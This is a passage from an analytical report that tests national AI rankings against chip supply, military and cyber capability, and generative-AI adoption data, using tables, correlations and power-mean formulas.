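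Chandler's examples suggest Singapore's capacity is real. The port uses AI to direct ships and time cargo deliveries. An official credits these systems with helping the port handle a surge in traffic in 2024, when shipping lines avoided the Red Sea. The port's operators were also preparing to license their software to other ports. Changi Airport uses AI to sort baggage and recognise faces at immigration. DBS, the region's largest bank, had nearly a thousand data scientists, analysts and engineers, up from 25 in 2017. Such uses may bring a country of six million more income than building the world's tenth-best language model. Singapore and the UAE also have some of the highest rates of AI use in the world, which is a separate test of the scores.

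This defence works better for Singapore than for Saudi Arabia, whose rise came mainly from a pledge, or Luxembourg, whose lead comes largely from a small denominator. It also makes the index less useful for forecasting. If third place can mean either a strong developer or a skilled customer, a forecaster can't tell from the rank alone which to expect, and the two are in very different positions when a supplier changes its terms. SEA-LION's developers had this risk in mind. Darius Liu, one of the team's leaders, asked, "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?" By then Singapore had ranked third in the index for a year, and it was relying on a team of 25 to guard against that risk.

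## Do the scores track the capabilities that matter for national security?

Other countries share Singapore's worry that a foreign power might turn off the AI models they depend on. Chatham House found that middle powers increasingly treat their reliance on foreign cloud and AI providers, especially American ones, as a national security issue. One reason is the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies even if it is stored abroad.

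Security analysts commonly treat four capabilities as decisive: secure access to the best models, control of advanced chips, military use of AI, and cyber offence and defence. The last three were priorities for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that the US Congress created to advise it. In its final report in March 2021, the commission urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking, make its armed forces AI-ready by 2025, and prepare for AI-assisted hacking.

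None of the four main rankings has a pillar for military or cyber strength. The closest is Oxford Insights' resilience pillar, which includes how governments prepare for AI's risks to national security. In the corrected 2025 edition, which Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) published in January, Kenya scores 70.74 on this pillar and Israel scores 61.32. The rankings can therefore track military or cyber strength only indirectly, if what they measure correlates with it.

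| Country | Why it matters for security | Observer, 2025 | Stanford, 2024 edition | Oxford Insights, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Makes almost every leading AI chip | 16 | not included | 31 |
| Netherlands | Sole source of a machine needed to make such chips | 13 | outside top 10 | 4 |
| Israel | AI in targeting | 7 | outside top 10 | 16 |
| Ukraine | AI-guided drones | outside top 20 | not included | 41 |
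| Russia | AI-guided drones | outside top 20 | outside top 10 | 49 |
| North Korea | State hacking | outside top 20 | not included | 167 |

### Control of chips

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes AI chips as the most important physical input to training and running AI systems. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, the world's stock grew from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100s in early 2022 to 17.07 million at the end of 2025, about 340 times as much (own calculation). TSMC made nearly all of these chips. Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, warns that even a few days or weeks without Taiwan's factories would affect the supply and price of many products worldwide.

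Taiwan was only 16th in the Observer's 2025 ranking, even though other countries depend on it for advanced AI chips. Taiwan News reports that it came seventh on infrastructure but 27th on development, 30th on commercial ecosystem and 33rd on talent. Chiou Chyou-huey, who heads Taiwan's Industrial Development Administration, called the last three the bottlenecks that keep Taiwan out of the top ten.

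By our count, Taiwan ranks 42nd on Oxford Insights' AI infrastructure pillar, behind Indonesia, South Africa and Russia, which Western sanctions bar from buying advanced chips. The pillar covers computing capacity and data that people within a country can rely on, so chip factories that supply foreign customers probably add little to a country's score.

Stanford's ranking leaves out Taiwan. Fattorini and colleagues waived their minimum for data coverage for six countries of strategic importance, including Estonia, Mexico and Russia, but not for Taiwan. Their only chip indicator, semiconductor exports, was not used in the 2023 ranking and would have been a poor guide to AI chips. They describe it as covering diodes, transistors and photosensitive devices, which matches heading 8541 of the international customs classification. That heading includes solar cells but not integrated circuits, such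 as AI chips, which are classified separately.

The Netherlands does better. Oxford Insights ranks it fourth, mainly for governance and public sector adoption, where it scores about 94 points each, rather than for its role in chipmaking. It scores 69.85 on AI infrastructure, although the Dutch company ASML is the only source of the ultraviolet lithography machines that factories need for the most advanced chips, according to the Stimson Center's *Semiconductor Nationalism and the Global Chip Supply Chain*. The Observer's 13th place is somewhat better than the GDP baseline, since the Dutch and Taiwanese economies both rank around 20th in the world.

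Export controls are the clearest test of how much these positions matter. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML from shipping its most advanced machines to China. The United States then used the Foreign Direct Product Rule to cut off Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, from TSMC. The rule extends American export law to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. In 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced Nvidia chips to all of China to deny Beijing a military edge, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). The latest rules took effect on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC will halt some Chinese orders for chips of 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has an American licence. That leaves Chinese designers mostly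 with much older processes.

MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report by a Berlin research institute, shows how much export controls held back China's AI hardware. SMIC was the only Chinese company that could make 7-nanometre chips, and Huawei had access to up to 70% of its capacity, so SMIC's other customers had to compete for the rest. China could not yet make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Huawei had reportedly stockpiled it from South Korea before the controls took effect. DeepSeek considered Huawei's best chip at the time inadequate for training.

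China ranked second in both the Global AI Index and Stanford's ranking during this period. Fattorini and colleagues even listed infrastructure among China's strengths for 2023, the first full year of the 2022 chip export controls. Their infrastructure pillar doesn't measure whether a country can make or buy the next generation of chips.

Hosting TSMC does not justify ranking Taiwan second or third in power. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that a state can exploit a chokepoint only if it has legal authority over the companies there and institutions able to use that authority. The United States has used the chokepoint at TSMC far more than Taiwan has. As late as June 2026, Taiwan did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime. By November its economics ministry planned to align its rules with the American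 ones under a trade agreement, according to Chuang's *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (2026). Taiwanese companies had committed in January to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, and their government had agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit. The Lowy Institute's *Chips made Taiwan indispensable, AI can make it unstoppable* warns that other governments can turn Taiwan's strength into leverage against it.

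The rankings were therefore right to put the United States first if the criterion is leverage over chips, though it also ranks first by GDP. But they don't measure how vulnerable its chip supply is. TSMC is investing $165 billion in Arizona, but the Stimson Center expects Taiwan to go on making most advanced chips for the foreseeable future. The risk also extends beyond TSMC's factories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that a shortage of logic wafers, memory or packaging can limit how fast frontier computing grows, and that packaging was the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. China has its own chokepoint because it dominates the processing of rare earths, and it restricted exports of them in 2025 during its trade dispute with the United States.

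### Military use

Ukraine has probably gone furthest in putting AI into cheap weapons. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so Ukrainian companies build modules that lock on to the target and steer the drone for the last part of the flight. In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar reports that this autonomy raises the rate of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Nobody outside the war can check these figures, but an increase is plausible. Ukraine also has training data that few other countries could match. Reuters reported in December 2024 that one Ukrainian system had collected two million hours of battlefield video.

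Russia has AI weapons too. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian drone, the V2U, that can search for targets by itself. Its computer came from China and contained an Nvidia module.

The best-known Israeli systems select targets. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, reported in 2023 and 2024 that the army used a system called the Gospel to propose buildings to attack in Gaza and another called Lavender to propose people. The magazine's sources said Lavender at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

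Israel is the only one of these three countries that ranks high, placing ninth in the 2024 Global AI Index and seventh in 2025. A link between its ranking and its army is credible because Chatham House describes its investment in military robotics and autonomous warfare as part of a long effort to develop technology and cybersecurity at home. Stanford's list omits Ukraine and includes Russia, but it had data for only 55% of Russia's indicators in 2023, down from 79% a year earlier.

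Oxford Insights ranks Ukraine 41st and Russia 49th, but this gap does not seem to reflect how well Ukraine has used AI against a much larger enemy. Ukraine ranks higher because of policy, governance, public services and resilience. Russia is ahead on AI infrastructure, by 57.23 to 52.40, and on development and diffusion, by 49.64 to 40.34. In *+14 spots in a year* (2025), written before the correction lowered Ukraine by one place, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation celebrates the rise with figures for digital services and legislation. It also mentions defence, but none of the index's six pillars measures military use.

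Russia's low rank is consistent with the weakness of its civilian AI industry. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, Kiselev (2026) describes GigaChat, one of the country's leading models, as a niche product for the domestic market, and blames sanctions, emigration and weak property rights for the technological gap. But an army can evidently put AI into drones without a strong commercial sector, if it can get foreign parts.

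These three cases come from countries at war, which limits what they can prove. Singapore has had no occasion to show what its armed forces can do with AI, so the lack of battlefield evidence doesn't count against its third place. Heavy use of AI also doesn't prove that it changed the course of a war. But the cases show that a low rank, or no rank, is no reason to assume a country's army will be slow to use AI.

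Much of this work doesn't show up in the indicators even when it isn't secret. Suppose a defence ministry pays a contractor $500 million for a targeting system. The payment is revenue for the contractor, so it does not appear in the data on private investment. The engineers have security clearances and are unlikely to publish papers or describe the project on LinkedIn. The contractor never releases the model, so it does not appear on the list of notable models, and the computers that run it are not in the Top500. The country's Stanford score therefore stays the same. If the ministry instead buys the system from a foreign company that raises money from investors, the purchase may even raise the score of that company's home country.

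### Cyber capability and access to models

AI has changed hacking too fast for annual rankings to reflect. Lynch reports that AI agents solved 15% of the problems in a cybersecurity test in 2024, the year Stanford's latest ranking covers, and have since solved 93%.

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Organisations outside the programme had to defend themselves with weaker tools, whatever their country's rank. Stanford's ranking would count Mythos as one more notable model for the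 United States, and would not lower any other country's score for being excluded from it.

Access can also end after a country has come to depend on it. In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the Israeli army was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls. Israel ranked in the top ten of the Global AI Index at the time. Britain ranks higher, but Chatham House considers fully homegrown AI economically and practically unrealistic for it, and the government's plan for computing power relies partly on foreign partners.

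The United States also has dependencies. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, good and easy to adapt. The Record's article on the report, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs warned that removing the models would take years. Cursor's maker had raised $2.3 billion from investors a year earlier, and that money counts towards American private investment in AI. An indicator can therefore count a company as a national strength even though it partly relies on a rival's technology.

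This dependence is milder than Israel's on Microsoft. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer stops releasing new ones, and American alternatives exist at a higher price. The more serious concern is that a model might contain flaws its users can't detect.

Attackers also benefit from other countries' models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80% to 90% of the work. North Korean operatives had also used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American companies. North Korea ranks 167th of 195 in the Oxford Insights index, yet the FBI held it responsible for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. There is no public evidence that the theft depended on AI, but the theft shows that a state can hack very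 effectively with almost none of what the index measures. Such a state has much to gain from capable models that anyone can download.

### Averages and bottlenecks

Better indicators for chips, armies and access would not fully solve the problem, because an average lets a country make up for a missing essential with strength elsewhere. The example below gives two invented countries scores out of 100 on four capabilities and combines them in three ways. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean multiplies the *n* scores and takes the *n*th root:

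$$G = (x_1 \times x_2 \times \dots \times x_n)^{1/n}$$

The minimum rule takes the lowest score and ignores the rest.

| Invented figures, own calculation | Country P | Country Q |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 95 | 65 |
| Talent | 90 | 60 |
| Models | 85 | 60 |
| Secure supply of chips | 10 | 55 |
| Arithmetic mean | 70.0 | 60.0 |
| Geometric mean | 51.9 | 59.9 |
| Minimum | 10 | 55 |

P wins by ten points on the arithmetic mean but loses on the geometric mean and the minimum rule. The choice of rule also changes how much each policy raises the score. Raising P's score for models from 85 to 95 adds 2.5 points to its arithmetic mean, and so does raising its score for chip supply from 10 to 20. On the geometric mean, the better models add only 1.5 points, while the extra chips add 9.8. On the minimum rule, the better models add nothing (own calculations).

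Composite scores can use a different rule. The United Nations switched the Human Development Index to a geometric mean in 2010, so that a high income could no longer fully offset poor health. Stanford could not do the same without changing its scaling, because its formula gives the lowest-scoring country on each indicator a zero, and a single zero makes a geometric mean zero.

All three rules belong to one family, the power mean:

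$$M_r = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}$$

The formula gives the arithmetic mean when *r* = 1, the geometric mean as *r* approaches 0, and the minimum as *r* falls towards minus infinity. The right value of *r* depends on how easily a country can replace one capability with another. China's experience suggests that chips are hard, but not impossible, to replace. MERICS describes Chinese servers that rival Nvidia's in performance by using far more chips and electricity, and China has abundant electricity. DeepSeek also built R1 under the export controls, although it had access to Nvidia chips. A strict minimum rule would have wrongly predicted that China could not get near the frontier.

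Another weakness of the minimum rule is that no country has the whole supply chain for AI chips. If the rule counted only what a country makes at home, the United States would score badly on factories, Taiwan on lithography machines and the Netherlands on AI chips. In practice, a country needs secure access rather than domestic production, and that access depends on allies, contracts and stockpiles. An analyst would have to judge how likely each supplier is to cut the country off, which can't be determined from statistics on either country alone.

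### The long contest

Bottlenecks matter most when a country has no time to get around them. Over twenty years, it may build its own factories or find another supplier, and it will need researchers, engineers and functioning institutions to do so. That need is the best argument for using broad scores to measure national power.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that gains most from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computers, is the one that spreads it most widely through its economy. These technologies have uses in almost every industry, and Ding argues that spreading them takes decades. He disputes a common theory that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and taking the profits while its lead lasts. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in the chemical industry, but the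 United States became the leading economic power because its manufacturers adopted new machine tools and methods much more widely. Japan later took the lead in consumer electronics and important parts of the chip industry, but it did not overtake the United States, where computers spread further through the economy.

Ding and Allan Dafoe extend the argument to armies in *Engines of Power* (2023). They use the history of electricity to argue that general-purpose technologies change warfare broadly and after a long delay, and that countries with a strong industrial base gain most. On this view, Ukraine's drones are little guide to who will have the strongest armed forces in 2045, and Russia's weak commercial sector would matter more than its V2U drone. Kiselev recalls that Loren Graham, a historian of Soviet science, warned a Russian economic forum in 2016 that Russia had a long record of inventing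 new technologies and failing to commercialise them.

But the existing scores are poor measures of what Ding considers important. Ding emphasises a broad supply of ordinary engineers who can apply a technology, more than a small group of star researchers. Stanford's 2024 edition gives papers and citations nearly 12% of the weight. How common AI skills are among workers in general gets 1.09%, and the share of job adverts that ask for such skills gets none (own calculation from the weights). A score designed to test Ding's theory would give these skill measures more weight than papers and citations. The test would also take a long time, since the first Global AI Index is only seven years old and the shifts in power that Ding describes took decades.

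The bottleneck in chips also limits wide use of AI. A country needs computing power to run models in its factories, hospitals and army as well as to train them, and MERICS found that hardware problems still hindered wider deployment in China. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2021), Ding and Dafoe themselves treat dependence on foreign suppliers as one reason an asset can be strategic.

AI may also differ from electricity in how much it makes a country depend on foreign suppliers. A country that electrified its factories in 1900 usually had its own power stations, which a foreign government could not switch off. If a country runs its offices and army on another country's models, it becomes more productive, but each new use gives the supplier more leverage. The spread of AI could therefore raise that country's national income while weakening its national security.

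## Do the scores predict who adopts AI?

Adoption is the outcome closest to what the readiness indices are meant to measure, so it is the one they have the best chance of predicting. Microsoft publishes the widest comparison of adoption between countries, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period.

| Share using generative AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
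|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Japan | 16.7% | 19.1% | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The 2025 figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, and the first-quarter 2026 figures from its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The second-quarter figures come from two news reports, one from the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026) and the other IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The IT之家 report gives 70.1% for the UAE, which is the previous quarter's figure. The United States ranked 24th in late 2025 and 21st in both the first and second quarters of 2026.

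Stanford's 2026 report uses similar numbers. Lynch gives adoption rates of 61% for Singapore, 54% for the UAE and 28.3% for the United States, which ranks 24th, and says that adoption correlates strongly with GDP per head. The Singaporean and American figures match Microsoft's for late 2025, so the UAE's 54% should probably be 64%.

### How Microsoft counts users

Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain the method. They start with Windows users who share usage data with Microsoft, and work out how many of them visit any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. They then scale the result up to the whole working-age population:

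$$\text{AI users} = \text{share of Microsoft users who use AI} \times \text{share of people with a computer} \times \text{adjustment for phones}$$

The adjustment for phones assumes that people divide their AI use between phones and computers in the same way as they divide the rest of their internet use. This is a big assumption for countries where most people have only a phone.

When few users in a country share their data, Misra and colleagues blend the country's figure with the world average. For example, if 60% of Microsoft's users in a country use AI, compared with 30% worldwide, but they share data half as often as average, the blended figure is 45%. The correction mostly affects parts of Europe, so some European countries probably use more AI than the table of results suggests.

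The method misses other people entirely. It makes no separate estimate for countries with fewer than two million people. The results omit some of these countries, such as Estonia, and give others, such as Suriname, only a regional average. In all, 36 of the 147 economies have only a regional average. Data are thin for Russia, Iran and to some extent China, and the 19 services do not include Doubao, one of the most popular Chinese chatbots. A clerk whose employer has built AI into its own software may also go uncounted.

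Other measures have different limitations. Anthropic's figures cover only Claude, which it doesn't offer in China or Russia. An OECD analysis, *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, uses web traffic, which counts visits rather than people. The choice of measure can greatly change the ranking. Misra and colleagues point out that when World Bank researchers ranked countries by ChatGPT traffic per internet user, Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis ranked highest, probably because a few heavy users can dominate the data in a tiny country.

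### Readiness against income

Misra and colleagues report that their five leading countries for AI use all rank in the top 20 of several AI indices. This test is lenient because it ignores countries that rank high but use little AI. A rank correlation accounts for both those countries and countries that rank low but use a lot of AI.

In the second half of 2025, AI use correlated more strongly with GDP per head than with AI readiness across the 108 economies that have their own estimate from Microsoft, a GDP figure in the table by Misra and colleagues, and a place in the Oxford Insights ranking by Iida and colleagues. The rank correlation with AI use is 1 − 6 × 28,452 / (108 × 11,663) = 0.86 for GDP per head and 1 − 6 × 54,960 / (108 × 11,663) = 0.74 for readiness (own calculations). Misra and colleagues found 0.83 for GDP per head with slightly earlier data.

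Income therefore predicts AI use better than the readiness score, which combines 69 indicators. Readiness has a correlation of 0.76 with income, but it still adds some predictive value. Its partial correlation with AI use, controlling for income, is 0.25 (own calculation). With 108 countries, chance alone would rarely produce a figure that high, but readiness accounts for only about 6% of the variation in AI use that income leaves unexplained.

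The comparison is slightly unfair to readiness, because Microsoft multiplies its usage figures by the share of people with a computer, which depends heavily on income. Among people who are already online, the gap between rich and poor countries mostly disappears. Misra and colleagues found that 23% of people online used AI in the 15 economies with the lowest internet access, compared with 20% elsewhere. In Zambia, the rate was 12% for the whole working-age population but 34% for those online. Income and readiness thus predict adoption in large part because they predict internet access, which is easy to measure directly.

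This first test also compares a December 2025 ranking with use in the same half-year, so it shows agreement rather than prediction. Microsoft's list of the 25 leading economies for January to March 2026 allows a small test on a later outcome.

| Economy | AI use, January to March 2026 | Oxford Insights rank, 2025 | GDP per head ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 70.1% | 19 | 49.0 |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 7 | 84.7 |
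| Norway | 48.6% | 10 | 87.9 |
| Ireland | 48.4% | 17 | 103.9 |
| France | 47.8% | 2 | 44.7 |
| Spain | 44.2% | 13 | 33.5 |
| New Zealand | 43.0% | 37 | 48.3 |
| United Kingdom | 42.2% | 3 | 49.5 |
| Netherlands | 42.1% | 4 | 64.6 |
| Qatar | 41.8% | 54 | 80.2 |
| Australia | 39.5% | 9 | 64.8 |
| Belgium | 39.0% | 30 | 54.7 |
| Israel | 38.1% | 16 | 52.6 |
| Switzerland | 37.8% | 26 | 99.6 |
| Canada | 37.3% | 12 | 53.4 |
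| South Korea | 37.1% | 5 | 33.1 |
| Sweden | 36.1% | 23 | 55.5 |
| Austria | 34.1% | 20 | 56.0 |
| Hungary | 32.2% | 35 | 22.1 |
| Taiwan | 31.8% | 31 | 32.4 |
| United States | 31.3% | 1 | 82.8 |
| Denmark | 31.2% | 11 | 68.5 |
| Germany | 31.1% | 6 | 54.3 |
| Poland | 31.0% | 24 | 22.1 |
| Italy | 30.2% | 25 | 39.0 |

Twenty of the 25 economies ranked highest for readiness among the 108 made this list. The other five were China, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Finland and Brazil. Picking the 25 richest economies would have matched 22 of the list's members, and repeating Microsoft's list from the previous half-year would have matched all 25 (own counts).

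Within narrower groups, both predictors lose most of their power:

| Own calculation | Economies | Correlation of readiness with use | Correlation of GDP per head with use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with their own estimate, late 2025 | 108 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| GDP per head of $4,000 to $14,000, late 2025 | 37 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| The 25 leading users, early 2026 | 25 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

Correlations nearly always shrink when the countries are more alike, and choosing the leading users shrinks them further. Still, a government is more likely to compare itself with its peers than with the whole world. The middle group is the only one where readiness correlates more strongly with AI use than income does, which fits Strauss's argument that GDP per head explains little among middle-income countries. But with 37 countries, a correlation needs to be above roughly 0.33 to be distinguishable from chance, and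 this one is 0.23. Viet Nam and Jordan use far more AI than their incomes suggest, while Thailand, 34th for readiness, uses less than half as much as Viet Nam.

### Countries above and below the line

Mandon's World Bank study, which predicts IMF scores from economic complexity, might seem to answer the question of prediction, because its complexity data are from 2021–22 and the scores from 2023. Mandon combines one complexity index based on exports with another based on research papers, and fits a straight line through 125 countries:

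$$\text{predicted IMF score} = a + b \times \text{economic complexity}$$

Complexity accounts for 79% of the variation in the scores. Mandon looks for "overperformers", countries that score higher than their complexity predicts and also above a minimum for their income group. Ten rich countries qualify, including Singapore, South Korea, Japan and Denmark. So do 14 poorer ones, such as Malaysia, Kazakhstan, India and Rwanda. The United States doesn't qualify, because its high score is about what its complexity predicts.

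This design can show which countries have unusually high readiness scores for their kind of economy, but not whether they will go on to use more AI, because it predicts readiness scores rather than AI use. A country's distance from the line is also hard to interpret. Mandon attributes much of it to good policy, but it reflects everything the line doesn't account for, including errors in the data. Kazakhstan, for instance, exports mostly oil, gas and minerals, which lowers its measured complexity and therefore its predicted score, so even an ordinary score looks unusually high.

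If overperformance reflects real preparation, the overperformers should use more AI than their incomes suggest, which can be checked against Microsoft's later figures. Of the 24 overperformers, 22 are among the 108 economies above. Nine of them ranked higher for AI use in late 2025 than for GDP per head (New Zealand by 12 places), 12 ranked lower (Japan by 29), and Norway was third on both. Of the countries Mandon names as scoring below the line, six have the necessary data, and three of those, including the Philippines, ranked higher for AI use than for income (own calculations). On this rough test, countries that overperformed on readiness in 2023 did not generally use more AI than their incomes suggested two years later.

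### The American exception

The United States is the hardest country to reconcile with the readiness indices. Oxford Insights ranks it first, it is the fifth-richest of the 108 economies, and it builds most of the best models, yet a smaller share of people use AI there than in Hungary. Leaving it out of the 25 leading users raises the correlation of AI use with readiness from 0.17 to 0.28, and with income from 0.30 to 0.36 (own calculation).

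Microsoft concludes that leading in innovation and infrastructure isn't enough to spread AI widely. It contrasts the United States with the UAE, which appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and used AI in public services for years before ChatGPT. About 67% of people in the UAE trust AI, compared with 32% of Americans. Trust can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft reports that it is as low in Western Europe as in the United States, yet France, Ireland and Spain all have much higher rates of use than the United States. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in this account, since it sells AI and has invested heavily in the UAE.

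Oxford Insights' score has a more specific problem with the United States, because one of its pillars combines developing AI with spreading it. Iida and colleagues give the United States the highest score on this "development and diffusion" pillar, 88.16. China is second with 74.67, although Microsoft estimates its AI use at only 16.3%. The UAE scores 57.34. It ranks second to Estonia on public sector adoption but has the lowest resilience score among the top 20. An index that gave more weight to actual use would rank the UAE well above 19th.

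America's position also depends on whether adoption is measured as a rate or a total. Microsoft's rates for late 2025 imply about 160 million users in China, 155 million in India and 60 million in the United States, while the UAE and Singapore together have fewer than ten million. The three larger totals are this report's rough calculations, based on working-age populations of about 970 million, 980 million and 220 million respectively. The total is more relevant to market size or the amount of data a company can collect, while the rate is a better measure of how far AI has spread through a society.

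The national average also hides differences within the country. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* adds state and county estimates and finds that use is uneven.

### What individual use leaves out

Microsoft's measure counts a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe the same as a programmer who has AI agents working all day. This can affect a country's rank, as South Korea's rise from 25th place in early 2025 to 12th in mid-2026 shows. Microsoft gives three reasons for the rise in 2025, including a craze for turning photographs into pictures in the style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli. Many people who joined in apparently went on to use AI for other things, but the craze itself did little for the economy.

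Another reason is that OpenAI's models became much better at Korean. On South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. No indicator of Korean skills, laws or infrastructure could have recorded this improvement in advance, because it took place in an American company. The government also introduced AI policies in 2025. South Korea, which Oxford Insights ranks fifth, may have been quick to take advantage of better models because it was well prepared. But Japan is also well prepared, at 14th, and was only 48th in use in early 2026.

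Individuals can also adopt AI faster than firms do. In a Microsoft survey reported in Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026), 66% of AI users in Singapore said they were producing work they couldn't have produced a year earlier. Only 24% thought their leaders were clearly aligned on an AI strategy, slightly below the world average of 26%. *Taiwan outpaces world in AI adoption, but firms lack strategy, Microsoft finds* (Jing, 2026) describes a similar gap in Taiwan. Firms usually have to reorganise work before a new technology raises productivity much, so a high rate of personal use may take years to raise national income, if it ever does.

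Relatively few people in Japan use AI, but Microsoft reports that Japanese developers uploaded 129% more code changes to GitHub in early 2026 than a year earlier, compared with a 78% increase worldwide. More uploads don't necessarily mean better software, but a few hundred thousand programmers with good tools could plausibly matter more to an economy than millions of occasional chatbot users.

Whose models people use also matters strategically. South Korea is the second-largest market for paid ChatGPT subscriptions, so its rapid adoption sends money to an American company. The United States can therefore profit from AI use in the 20 countries ranked above it. China gains similarly from DeepSeek, whose market share is highest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, helped by its free chatbot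 and partnerships with Huawei. Neither readiness scores nor rates of use distinguish countries that supply AI from those that buy it.

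## Do narrower measures predict better?

GDP per head predicted adoption better than a readiness score that combines 69 indicators. A single well-chosen statistic might also predict frontier capability better than a composite score. The obvious candidates are counts of notable models, shares of AI computing power, highly cited research, the training of top researchers, and the recent trend in benchmark results. They should be tested in the same way as the rankings, by comparing what a reader could have learned from them by December 2024 with what Chinese laboratories did next.

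### What a reader could have known before R1

| Measure | Latest figures available in December 2024 | China's implied position |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 61 American, 15 Chinese (2023) | Far behind |
| Share of AI computing power | No comprehensive public data | Unknown; later data imply far behind |
| Highly cited research | China first in 57 of 64 technologies | Ahead in most fields |
| Top researchers | 47% had first degrees from China, 18% from the United States | Ahead in training, behind in employment |
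| Benchmark trend | American lead shrinking through 2024 | Close and catching up |

The count of notable models did not predict the improvement in Chinese models. Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), a summary of Stanford HAI's latest annual report, gives 40 American models and 15 Chinese for 2024. China's count was therefore the same as in 2023, even though its models did much of their catching up in 2024. The ratio of American to Chinese models fell from 4.1 to 2.7 only because the American count dropped, and Stanford published the 2024 figures after R1 had come out. China's count rose in 2025, about a year after its models improved. There were 50 American models and 30 Chinese that year, a ratio of 1.7 (own calculations).

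Computing power would have been a worse guide to the trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere, compiled data on 500 large clusters of AI chips. It found that the United States had about 75% of total performance in March 2025 and China 15%, down from about 40% in early 2022, although patchy data may explain part of China's fall. Anyone who had seen these shares in 2024 would have expected China to lose ground, but nobody could have used them as a forecast because they came out in April 2025.

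The same data are more useful for predicting which countries have frontier laboratories at all. The United States and China together had 90% of the computing power, and Pilz and colleagues describe the roles of Britain, Germany and Japan as marginal. A forecaster who picked only countries with more than a tenth of the total would have chosen the United States and China and avoided the false alarms over Singapore, Spain and the UAE.

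Research data, by contrast, favored China. The Critical Technology Tracker, run by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, measures each country's share of the most-cited 10% of papers in a field. In August 2024 it ranked China first in 57 of 64 technologies, including machine learning, up from three in the mid-2000s. This suggested that China had the scientific base for a frontier laboratory. But the United States still led in seven fields, including natural language processing, the field closest to chatbots. Citations also wrongly suggest strength in some cases, such as India's first place for conference papers.

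The figures on researchers come from MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank that studied who published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In its 2024 update, 47% of the top researchers had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, up from 29% three years earlier. More of them still worked in the United States (42%) than in China (28%), but China's share had risen from 11%. Of the five measures, this one has the most convincing link to what happened. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in April 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked outside China. Even so, no one could have predicted from the talent data whether a Chinese laboratory would catch up in 2025 or in 2030.

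Benchmark results were the only measure that showed the models themselves improving, and anyone could check them month by month, but extrapolating from them was much less reliable. The American lead on Arena shrank by 7.6 points, to 1.7%, in the 13 months to February 2025. Another 13 months at that pace would have put China 5.9% ahead in March 2026, but it was 2.7% behind. The trend missed by 8.6 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by one (own calculations).

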